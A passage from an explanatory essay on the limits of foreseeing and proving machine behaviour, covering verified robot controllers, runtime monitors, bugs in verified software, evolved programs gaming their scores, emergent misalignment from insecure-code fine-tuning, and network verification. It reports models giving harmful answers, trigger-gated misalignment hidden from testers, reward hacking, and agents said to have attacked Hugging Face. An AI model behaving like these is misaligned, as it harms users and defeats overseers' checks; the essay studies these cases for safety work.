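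Such a reasoner comes to trust its axioms to a considerable extent. If they are ZFC, it becomes nearly certain over time that no proof of up to n symbols derives a contradiction from ZFC, where n may grow as fast as any computable function of the day. It would therefore be nearly certain that the robot searching ZFC for a contradiction will stop at red lights for an enormous time to come. But if ZFC is consistent, the probability the reasoner gives to the claim that the robot will *always* stop tends to a limit below 1. The reasoner also roughly trusts its future self. Assuming that it will later give a claim a probability above p, it already gives the claim a probability of about p or more. These guarantees hold in the long run, and there is no general way to tell on a given day how close they are to being met.

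A robot also has to make decisions. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, count an agent as trusting another agent, or its later self, if it wouldn't prefer to modify that agent when given the chance. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. One version chooses a whole policy at once, specifying an action for every possible observation. They assume that a policy's value depends only on outward behaviour. For every policy that involves rewriting the agent's own program, another produces the same behaviour without rewriting anything. The two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

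Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because a single calculation fixes every action in advance and no agent really has to trust another. A second version chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets what it pressed, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a chance q that its other choice is green, it expects 10q dollars from green and 5(1 − q) from red. It chooses red whenever q is below one third, even though pressing green twice would earn more. To show that this version doesn't prefer to rewrite itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that such failures don't happen, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" for the agent to make about itself.

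They present their proofs as sketches. Even complete proofs would show only that an agent has no wish to change itself, which could also be true of a robot with a harmful aim.

### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

Demski and colleagues rejected their simplest result because of what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean principle: a theory of trust must allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who thought authors can't portray in detail characters much more intelligent than themselves.

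Yudkowsky uses chess to explain this uncertainty. An amateur playing a champion can be confident of losing without knowing how. If the amateur could always predict the champion's moves, the amateur could make those moves and play equally well. Suppose the amateur can narrow each of the champion's moves down to three equally likely ones. Over 40 moves, the chance of guessing them all is 1 in 3⁴⁰, or about 1 in 12 billion billion, but the chance of correctly predicting the winner may still be over 99%.

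The champion could be a program that the amateur wrote, and the amateur could then work out each move by running a copy on another computer. Vingean uncertainty is about what makers can foresee from their own understanding of chess. An amateur who runs the copy is borrowing the program's skill, so this doesn't contradict the claim that someone who could predict the moves could play as well.

The program is in a similar position regarding its own later moves, since it would not need to search for a move it already knew. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* examines what an agent should do if it finds a proof in its own theory that it will take a certain action. The agent could act as the proof predicts or defy it, and the paper describes pitfalls in both. Suppose a robot at a fork searches all proofs in T of up to a million symbols, turns the opposite way if one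 of them predicts its turn, and otherwise turns left. If T is consistent, the search finds no such proof, because the robot would then do the opposite and T could prove that too. The robot therefore turns left, and its maker can derive this by writing out the whole run, but the derivation must be longer than a million symbols.

The amateur can be confident about who will win a chess game without working out the moves. The amateur may rely on the champion's record, or on knowing that the program examines millions of positions and picks moves that lead to good ones. But the amateur must also know what the program is trying to achieve. In the variant of chess where the player who loses all their pieces wins, a strong program gives its queen away as soon as it can, and an onlooker who didn't know the rules had changed would confidently predict the wrong result.

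Even someone who knows a robot's aim can foresee only what that aim covers. A maker may be almost certain that a highly capable delivery robot will bring the parcel by noon but have no idea whether it will take the path or cross the flower beds.

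## Proofs that rest on a wrong or incomplete description

A robot may cross the flower beds because nobody thought of them when setting its goal. Its makers can also be wrong about the robot itself or the ground it drives on, and then even correct reasoning will lead them to expect something that doesn't happen. A controller that keeps robots from running into things is a good example, because the reasoning behind it is simple and a computer has checked the proof.

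### A proved controller on a wet floor

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, studied wheeled robots that repeatedly decide how to move. Such a robot may always brake, and once it has stopped it may stay where it is. It may accelerate along a new curve only if every obstacle is far enough away. To find out how far is enough when the obstacles stand still, let s be the robot's speed, A its greatest acceleration, b the deceleration that its brakes are sure to provide, and e the longest time before its next decision. In the worst case, the robot accelerates straight towards an obstacle for e seconds and then has to brake:

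1. While accelerating, it travels es + Ae²/2 and reaches the speed s + Ae.
2. Braking from a speed v takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the robot travels another v²/(2b). With v = s + Ae, this comes to s²/(2b) + (A/b)(Ae²/2 + es).
3. Together, the two distances are

s²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Ae²/2 + es).

Mitsch and colleagues extended the proof to robots that drive in curves among any number of obstacles. Their model picks an arbitrary obstacle before each decision to accelerate, so what they prove about it holds for every obstacle. The loop invariant is that the distance to the obstacle exceeds the stopping distance, s²/(2b). Multiplied by 2b, this is the condition that let the car accelerate towards a stoplight. With the theorem prover KeYmaera, they proved that a robot which starts at rest and clear of obstacles never touches a stationary one, however long it runs.

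If s = 1 m/s, b = 2 m/s², A = 1 m/s² and e = 0.1 s, the safe distance is 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.105, or about 0.41 metres. Suppose an obstacle is just beyond that distance and the robot accelerates for a tenth of a second. It covers 10.5 centimetres and reaches 1.1 m/s, then brakes over the next 30 centimetres and stops just short of the obstacle.

Now suppose someone has mopped the floor, and the brakes provide only 1 m/s². The safe distance is 0.5 + 2 × 0.105, or about 0.71 metres, but the controller still uses 0.41. After accelerating, the robot needs about 60 centimetres to stop and has only 30, so it hits the obstacle at almost 0.8 m/s. It would have hit the obstacle even if it had braked at once, because stopping from 1 m/s takes half a metre on this floor.

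The theorem still holds after the crash, because it covers every positive value of b, on wet floors and dry ones. The false premise is that the brakes provide 2 m/s². Mitsch and colleagues point out that b can be the braking power achievable on the current terrain, and that verification cannot show whether a model is realistic. The makers could set b to 1 everywhere, but the robot would then be slower. For a robot that decides every 0.05 seconds, the paper gives a top speed through a doorway of 0.85 m/s when b is 2, and 0.61 m/s when b is 1. Even b = 1 might be too high for an icy floor.

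### Checking the premises while the robot runs

A robot can check for false premises while driving. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives a monitor from the verified model. The monitor is a formula into which the robot inserts its latest measurements. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* presents ModelPlex as a way to transfer a proof from a model to a real machine, since the proof alone covers the machine only to the extent that the model is adequate.

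*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of a safety model for self-driving cars, explains how the monitor completes the proof. Before the robot runs, its makers prove

Start → [α]Safe,

which means that every run of the model α from a permitted starting state ends in a safe state. While the robot runs, the monitor compares two measured states, one from the previous sample and one from the current sample, and checks whether some run of α leads from the earlier to the later. If it does, and the earlier state was a permitted starting state, the current state must be safe.

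Monitors can also check each command before it reaches the motors, like the filter that replaces "drive" with "stop" at a red light. Nobody then has to verify the software that steers the robot. For the robots above, a command to brake always passes, while a command to accelerate passes only if the obstacle is beyond the safe distance. If a command fails the check, the robot takes a fail-safe action such as stopping.

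On the wet floor, every command passes, because the controller and the monitor use the same value of b. The check on the robot's motion reveals the problem too late. According to the model, braking for a tenth of a second should slow the robot from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, but it is still moving at 1.0 m/s. By then the obstacle is about 20 centimetres away, and the robot needs 50 to stop. The fail-safe action doesn't help, because it is to brake, and the robot is already braking.

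*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that such monitors detect departures from the model at the earliest possible moment, but only through the physical effects of those departures. Weak brakes have no effect on a robot's motion until it brakes. If the model were right, a fallback that intervened at that moment would still be in time, but on the wet floor the fallback relies on brakes that are weaker than the model assumes. The robot could test its brakes gently every few metres, but its makers would still have to assume that the floor ahead is no more slippery than the floor behind.

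The monitor also depends on the sensors. If a pane of glass returns no echo, the readings are the same as on an empty pavement, which the model allows, so the monitor detects nothing wrong before the robot hits the glass. Makers can account for imprecise measurements, as Mitsch and colleagues do by adding the largest possible error in the robot's position to the safe distance, but the proof then also assumes that the error never exceeds that size.

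### Models and the world

In the 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists argued about whether a proof could establish anything about a physical machine. Brian Cantwell Smith opened *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with the false alarm of 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning system at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had detected the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for.

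Smith pointed out that people write both programs and specifications in terms of some model of the world, and that a model is useful only because it leaves almost everything out. The computer, however, acts on the world itself, including whatever the model omits. Logicians have a detailed theory of how sentences relate to models, but Smith thought nobody had a comparable theory of how models relate to the world. A "proof of correctness" therefore shows only that a program agrees with a specification, which Smith proposed calling "relative consistency".

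The definition of entailment supports him on this point, because it covers only situations in which the premises are true. Inference from the premises cannot show whether this corridor, on this morning, is one of those situations.

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof can never guarantee how a program will perform on a real machine. We can prove what a program does on an abstract machine because that machine follows its rules by definition. A physical computer follows them only if its parts work, which we can learn only from experience.

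Ten computer scientists protested in a letter to the journal that had published Fetzer's article. They thought he had misrepresented program verification, because people who verify programs know that hardware can fail. The logician Jon Barwise saw the dispute as part of a general problem, since applied mathematics always concerns models. A bridge engineer's calculations also describe idealised steel, but the engineer still needs them to design a safe bridge. Makers can also extend their proofs from the program to the compiler and then to the design of the processor, but the proofs still end at a description of the hardware. Avra Cohn, who had worked on proofs about a microprocessor called Viper, wrote in 1989 that logical reasoning applies only to descriptions of devices and intentions, not to the devices and intentions themselves.

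Fetzer's conclusion seems correct, and few of his critics denied it in this narrow form, but it is not a reason to give up proofs. For robots, Smith's gap is usually wider. Processors execute billions of instructions as their descriptions require, but streets and floors are full of things that no model includes. The robot that crashed on the wet floor did so even though its computer had worked correctly.

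### Where verified software has failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers found 16 faults by reading and testing the code.

A few years earlier, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) had tested compilers, which translate code into instructions for a processor, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs, and compared what each program did when translated by different compilers. They reported more than 325 faults in 11 compilers, including CompCert, whose developers had verified most of it. The table shows where the faults in the verified systems were, leaving out a handful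 of crashes in CompCert.

| System | Unverified code around the core | Specification or model | Verification tools | Verified core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CompCert | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the servers' faults were in the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. For example, when Verdi replaced a saved copy of its data, this code erased the old copy before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between destroyed both. Chapar's proof assumed a network that delivers every message exactly once. But its servers used UDP, a protocol that can lose or repeat messages, and a repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data.

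One of Verdi's eight faults is harder to classify because it occurred in code generated from a verified function. When a server that had missed more than 500,000 requests tried to catch up, this function ran out of stack memory and crashed the leading server. The proof did not cover the limits of that memory. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the crash to the environment in which the function ran, so they count it with the shim layer. The crash is close to the kind of failure Fetzer had in mind, since the function was correct on an abstract machine but not on the real one.

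IronFleet's specification did not require that a repeated request take effect only once. The program ensured this anyway, but it still passed verification after researchers changed seven lines to disable the feature. The developers replied that this was not part of the property they had set out to prove. The tools also had a fault: if the prover crashed, any program could appear verified, even one that asserted a falsehood. The developers would then see a success message although the inference had not been completed.

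The empty last column is still impressive. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistake in how the three systems carried out their protocols, the rules by which servers agree with one another. They counted 12 such mistakes among 555 faults in one year of reports about four unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users. But they offer a plausible explanation for the difference, which is that a verified component can violate a verified property only if the code contains a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, happens to hide it.

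Six of the eight faults found in CompCert were in unverified code, and they made it translate programs wrongly without warning. In one case, the translated program treated −1 as larger than a number that could only be 0 or 1. The other two faults came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in certain instructions. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction containing −44,432, which doesn't fit into the available 16 bits. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, so this did no harm. Yang and colleagues then spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no faults in its middle stages, although they had found faults there in every other compiler they tested.

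Cases from 2026 are similar, though people disagree about how to describe them. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* concerns a compression program proved correct in Lean. Its writer ran the program on many generated inputs and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. *Formally Verified Code* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026) reports two faults in 105 million executions, both outside the verified code. Weissenbacher (2026) objected to a claim that the faults were in verified code, and noted that the blog post attributed one of them, which could make the program unavailable, to a missing specification.

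Cryspen, a company that sells verified cryptographic software, is the subject of a sharper dispute. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) announced four proposed corrections to Cryspen's libraries in February and added a fifth finding in March. Cryspen answered that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software disputes this in *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026). Both companies have an interest in the answer. Cryspen does acknowledge in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code, has had several bugs since 2017.

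These counts depend on where people looked, and the faults differ in whether inference could have found them. A maker who drew every consequence of all of Verdi's code, including the unverified part, would have found that a crash could destroy both copies of the data. To find Chapar's fault, the maker would also have needed a true description of UDP. Neither complete inference nor a true description of UDP would have revealed that IronFleet's specification lacked something its users might expect.

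### Specifications that were met but not meant

Sometimes the description is accurate and the system meets its specification, but the makers still don't want the result. Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures know this problem well, because they have to state their goal as a score. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected 32 cases from more than 50 researchers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

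In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and scored them by their average speed over ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, sometimes adding a somersault. If speed is measured at the middle of the body, a stiff creature 20 metres tall scores about 1 m/s by toppling. Sims solved the problem by letting the creatures settle before measuring their speed.

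A researcher named Krcah, who wanted creatures that could jump, later had to correct his score more than once. He first rewarded the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some creatures became tall towers that never moved. He then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, and some scores rose almost tenfold. The highest-scoring creatures were now long poles with a heavy top. They kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

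A program can also meet its specification without doing what its makers intended. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving them until they pass a set of tests. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted because it contains no two numbers in the wrong order. Researchers could even have proved that this program met the specification. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each as many times as before.

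Faults in a simulator can produce equally strange results. In the 1990s Robert Feldt evolved programs to brake landing aircraft without subjecting them to too much force. Some programs applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded a force close to zero, which earned a perfect score. Feldt's goal of gentle braking was sound, but the simulator misrepresented the aircraft, and the same force would have broken a real one apart.

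We can tell a faulty simulator from a badly chosen goal by asking whether the behaviour would score as well in the real world. A real tower of blocks would fall over much as Sims's creatures did, so his simulator was adequate and his goal was badly chosen. Feldt's programs would have failed their first test on a real aircraft, so the fault was in the simulator. Testing on real hardware exposes faults of this second kind, but it may only confirm that a badly chosen goal can be met. To notice that the goal is wrong, someone has to watch what the machine does, like the engineer who saw the strange paths of Ronald and Sipper's imaginary litter robot.

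In another experiment with GenProg, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave full marks to it and to all its competitors. The researchers had assumed that the programs under test would leave the files alone. The mistake was therefore a false premise about the environment, rather than a fault in simulated physics or in the goal of matching the correct output, although *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* lists the case among the badly chosen scores.

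Makers of robots face the same choice when they decide what to prove. For moving obstacles, Mitsch and colleagues begin with "passive safety", which requires only that the robot has stopped before any collision. A robot that darts in front of a forklift truck and stops there satisfies this, even if the truck can't avoid hitting it. They therefore also prove "passive friendly safety", which requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. If other vehicles move at up to 1 m/s, passive safety raises the distance our robot needs on a dry floor from 0.41 to about 1.06 metres. If those vehicles also react within half a second and brake at 2 m/s², passive friendly safety raises it to about 1.81 metres. This is a better specification, but its proof also depends on the brakes of vehicles that the robot's makers didn't build.

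## Trained networks, whose behaviour nobody wrote down

An engineer can write the rule "accelerate only if every obstacle is far enough away" and prove things about it. But many robots also rely on neural networks, for instance to recognise pedestrians in camera images, and nobody writes the rules for these. A training program starts with a long list of numbers, called weights, and gradually adjusts them until the network scores well on a set of examples. The engineers choose the examples, the score and the method of adjustment, but not the final weights.

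The weights, together with the rules for using them, are a complete design description. Suppose a delivery robot has two cameras, and each supplies a hazard score between 0 and 1. A tiny network receives the two scores, x and y, and computes three numbers:

- a = x − y, or 0 if that is negative
- b = y, or 0 if that is negative
- output = a + b

If x is 0.7 and y is 0.4, then a is 0.3, b is 0.4 and the output is 0.7. If x is 0.2 and y is 0.9, the output is 0.9. The network always outputs the larger score, although its six weights (1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and 1) include no explicit instruction to compare the scores. A little algebra is enough to show this. But a large language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, can have billions of weights, and nobody knows how to work out all its behaviour from them.

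Act claims about a network are derivable, like those about any digital machine, because the weights, the input and any random numbers determine each output. Never claims bring a new difficulty because makers often can't state them formally. "The robot never drives on at red" can be stated formally, but there is no agreed formal version of "the model never misleads anyone". Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context. Honesty is no easier to define, because a lie is usually a statement the speaker doesn't believe, and there is no agreed way to find out from a network's weights what it believes, if it believes anything.

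Makers can still predict some things about trained systems, especially their average performance. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) reports that as developers train larger models on more data, overall performance improves smoothly enough to forecast, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. A maker might therefore know roughly how well the next model will predict text, but not whether it will be able to add three-digit numbers.

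### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

One of the best-documented surprises came from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, often to teach it a narrow skill. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the effect in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for code and the answer contained a security flaw, without comment or warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected.

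The model also changed in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Its answers included a claim that AIs should enslave humans and a suggestion to hire a hitman, given to a user who had had enough of their husband. Researchers call such behaviour misaligned because it conflicts with what the developers intended. Betley and colleagues asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and a similar check removed incoherent answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

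They then varied the training data to find out what mattered. Secure code did not have this effect, and the same insecure code did not have it either when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intention behind the answers matters as well as their content, because unrequested flaws look like the work of someone who wishes the user harm.

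Fine-tuning a model on sequences of numbers could have the same effect. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 14,927 sequences, in which numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, were frequent. The resulting models gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training examples. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model without the instruction had almost no effect.

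In principle, someone could have derived these results. The old weights, the examples, the training method and the random choices made during training determine the new weights. The new weights and the random numbers used in writing the answers then determine what the model answers to each question. But nobody knew a shorter way to derive the results than to train the model and ask it the questions. That is close to what Bedau called weak emergence. Betley and colleagues chose the word "emergent" for another reason. In research on language models, it refers to unexpected behaviours that appear only in sufficiently large or capable models.

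### Measuring the surprise

Predictions that experts make before seeing a result are better evidence that it was surprising than claims made afterwards. According to Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), researchers asked AI safety experts whether fine-tuning on narrow harmful tasks would cause broader misalignment, and the experts failed to predict that it would. The survey was pre-registered, meaning the researchers had recorded their plan in advance. A blog post is a weak source, but Betley and colleagues also write that their first findings surprised even researchers in the field.

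The result may become less surprising as researchers explain it. One group that Betley and colleagues cite looked inside fine-tuned models for features, which are recurring patterns of activity. Training on insecure code strengthened a feature that the group called a "toxic persona", which then also became active on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) recounts an argument by Soligo and colleagues that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on a single task. Intelligibberish describes similar evidence that the general solution fits the training examples better than the narrow one and is less sensitive to disturbances. Training that only reduces errors on the examples would then tend to produce the general solution. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* also asks whether the broad effect is "emergent" from the original model's perspective, and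 examines how similarly that model represents different data.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that misalignment rates depend on the small set of questions used, the choice of judge and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. The usual tests can also count a loss of ability as misalignment. Domingues and colleagues tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 sets of training data, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. A maker who knows only that a model has a rate of 20% may therefore not know what to expect from it.

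Superficial features of the data can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, and at first a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once. Much of this apparent cure depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. The paper concludes that the effect is considerably more brittle than earlier work implied. This makes prediction harder, because a maker would have to foresee the influence of details that seem irrelevant.

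Makers can also miss the effect. When Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only if a trigger was present, the models became misaligned only when that trigger appeared. *Emergent Misalignment*, a post on the original work, points out that the misalignment stays hidden from anyone who doesn't know the trigger. If a trigger occurs in one in a billion requests, a test of a million random requests has only about a 0.1% chance of including it.

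Language models can also meet the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose, as the evolved sorting program did when it returned an empty list. Betley and colleagues call this "reward hacking", in which a model exploits loopholes to get a high score during training. They cite a study in which fine-tuning on such behaviour led to broader misalignment, even though the tasks were harmless. A badly chosen score may therefore affect a model's behaviour beyond the task it was meant for.

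Makers sometimes have to investigate their own trained systems, as Coco did after its robot hit the bus shelter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a several-day attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports how three outside researchers then worked at OpenAI to form their own understanding of what the agents had done.

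### Proving things about weights

Even if nobody wrote the behaviour down, a program may be able to work it out from the weights. Researchers in network verification try to prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a given range. Suppose the maker needs a guarantee that the tiny network's output never exceeds 1.5, because a later part of the robot can't handle larger numbers.

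A quick method follows the possible range of each quantity through the network:

1. x and y are between 0 and 1, so x − y is between −1 and 1.
2. Therefore a is between 0 and 1, and b is between 0 and 1.
3. Therefore the output is between 0 and 2.

This reasoning is correct, but the limit of 2 is too loose to establish the guarantee. It allows a and b to both be 1, which can't happen, because a is 1 only when y is 0, and then b is 0 too. The method lost this connection when it treated the two ranges separately.

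Splitting the proof into two cases restores the connection. If x is at least y, the output is (x − y) + y = x, which is at most 1. If x is less than y, the output is 0 + y = y, which is also at most 1. This guarantees that the output never exceeds 1. But each unit like a, which either passes a number on or replaces it with 0, can double the number of cases. A network with 50 such units may have 2⁵⁰ cases, more than a thousand trillion.

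Verification programs can often rule out many cases at once, but no known method is fast for every network. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete for networks built from such units. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a program can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes". Here the question is whether some input breaks the limit, and a program can quickly check a proposed input by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, just as PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE, but here too a particular network may still be easy to verify.

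A network with fixed-length inputs has only finitely many inputs to check, so the difficulty is not undecidability. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no finite verifier can certify every policy-compliant case if the cases may be arbitrarily complex. A maker checking one network over one range of inputs has a narrower task, but it may still take too long.

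### Shorter proofs and looser guarantees

The short proof about the tiny network gave a loose limit and the longer one gave a tight limit, which illustrates a general trade-off. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others studied this trade-off in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a network's parts produce its behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work, explains the results in its post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

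Gross and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to find the largest of several numbers. They then constructed several proofs that its accuracy is at least a certain percentage. At one extreme, a proof can check every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a great many steps. If the network received four numbers between 0 and 99, there would be 100⁴, or 100 million, possible inputs. At the other extreme, a very short proof shows that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any network. The proofs in between use structure that the researchers had found in the network. A proof that uses more of this structure can be shorter while guaranteeing the same accuracy, or can guarantee a higher accuracy at the same length.

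ARC considers it unrealistic to hope that understanding a large network well enough will lead to a short proof with a strong guarantee. A proof has to allow for every way in which parts of the network could interact, including those that have little to do with the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds a possible error, which the proof has to treat as being as large as possible. In the tiny network, ignoring a single connection doubled the limit from 1 to 2. A large network has vastly more connections, so the worst case may be far from anything the network does.

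ARC also points out that it is hard to prove a lack of structure. The digits of π look random, and most mathematicians expect about one digit in ten to be 0, but nobody has proved it. Similarly, nobody can rule out a hidden pattern that would make the Antihydra machine halt.

ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which give a best guess based on the structure found so far, on the default assumption that there is no more. Such an explanation is defeasible, meaning that someone can overturn it by pointing out a pattern it missed. For example, suppose a researcher finds that one unit detects curves for another. To prove anything about the second unit's behaviour, the researcher would have to show that no other unit cancels the first one's signal. In a heuristic explanation, the researcher assumes that there is no such unit until someone finds one. ARC made a heuristic explanation of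 the transformer that Gross and colleagues had studied, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the limits in the proofs.

### Counting the surprise that remains

ARC measures how good an explanation is by "surprise accounting". It counts in bits, like the Shannon surprise:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first part counts how many things in the explanation happened to work out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems given the explanation. They correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the looseness of its guarantee, but both are in bits, so one can add them.

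ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each true or false. Two halves of the circuit receive the same eight inputs and process them with AND, OR and NOT gates. A final OR gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" whatever the inputs are. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, and ARC compares four explanations of this:

1. *No explanation.* Each of the 256 outputs could have been true or false, so the total surprise is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.
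2. *The last gate is an OR gate.* It could have been an AND gate, which costs 1 bit. An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so the total is 1 + 256 log₂(1/0.75), or about 107.25 bits.
3. *The NOT gates in the two halves match in a regular way.* This takes 15 more bits to describe. It makes the two results slightly more likely to differ, which raises the chance of "true" to 0.78125. The total is 16 + 256 log₂(1/0.78125), or about 107.17 bits.
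4. *Every AND gate in one half also corresponds to an OR gate in the other.* This costs 7 more bits, for a total of 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

The last explanation leaves no surprise because the patterns make one half of the circuit the exact negation of the other, by the rule that "not (p and q)" is equivalent to "(not p) or (not q)". For any inputs, one half is true and the other false, so the final gate always outputs "true". The explanation is therefore a proof. ARC had built the circuit this way on purpose, so there was no deeper pattern to find.

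The third explanation is barely better than the second because its 15 extra bits nearly cancel the improvement. Those bits become worthwhile only with the next step, so someone who wanted every discovery to reduce the total considerably might have stopped too early.

A proof doesn't always have the lowest total. Consider a circuit of the same kind with only two inputs, in which one half computes "p and q" and the other "(not p) or (not q)". With no explanation, the four possible inputs take 4 bits. The full explanation takes 5: one for the final gate, three for the pattern of NOT gates and one for the matching AND and OR gates. Noting only that the final gate is an OR gate gives a total of 1 + 4 log₂(1/0.75), or about 2.7 bits. For such a small circuit, leaving a few coincidences unexplained takes fewer bits than describing the whole pattern.

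The Lovelace Test left open whether a full trace counts as an explanation, a question that surprise accounting answers. Once someone has computed all 256 outputs, their Shannon surprise at the outputs is zero, but a list of the outputs still takes 256 bits as an explanation. ARC accepts such a list as good enough only if no other explanation takes fewer bits. By this standard, the engineer who could list every motor command of the evolved litter robot was right to feel that something was missing, if a shorter explanation existed.

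### Better estimates than sampling

ARC plans to find such explanations automatically. A program would start with a general form of explanation containing adjustable numbers, then tune them to reduce the total surprise by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment also used to train networks. ARC expects that this search would have to run alongside the network's own training. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* gives the current aim as predicting properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling does, with a certificate that the predictions are that accurate. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and counting what happens. It works well for common behaviour but poorly for behaviour with rare triggers.

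*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) uses a method called cumulant propagation, which starts with a summary of how the inputs vary and calculates how each layer of the network changes it. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution, beginning with its mean and variance.

Suppose the tiny network's inputs x and y are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Their difference x − y then has mean 0 and variance 1/6, and we approximate its distribution with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance. Under this approximation, the average of a, which is the difference with negative values replaced by 0, is √(1/6)/√(2π), or about 0.163. The average of b is 0.5, so we estimate an average output of 0.663. The true average is 2/3. We would need about 3,800 random inputs to get a typical error this small by sampling.

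The networks in the paper are larger, for instance with four hidden layers of 256 units each, but they are untrained and their weights are random. The method also needs a formal description of the inputs, which according to the paper is realistic for board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments. No such description exists for a delivery robot's street or for the requests people send to a chatbot. An average can also hide the rare disastrous outputs that worry a maker, because they hardly change it.

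The approach still has committed supporters. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's new executive director calls the search for mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet" and plans to use them to detect and correct misalignment. If the search succeeds, makers could estimate the risk of behaviour they have never observed. The estimate would give them good reasons for confidence but not a proof, because it would remain open to revision.

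### Checking outputs instead of understanding the network

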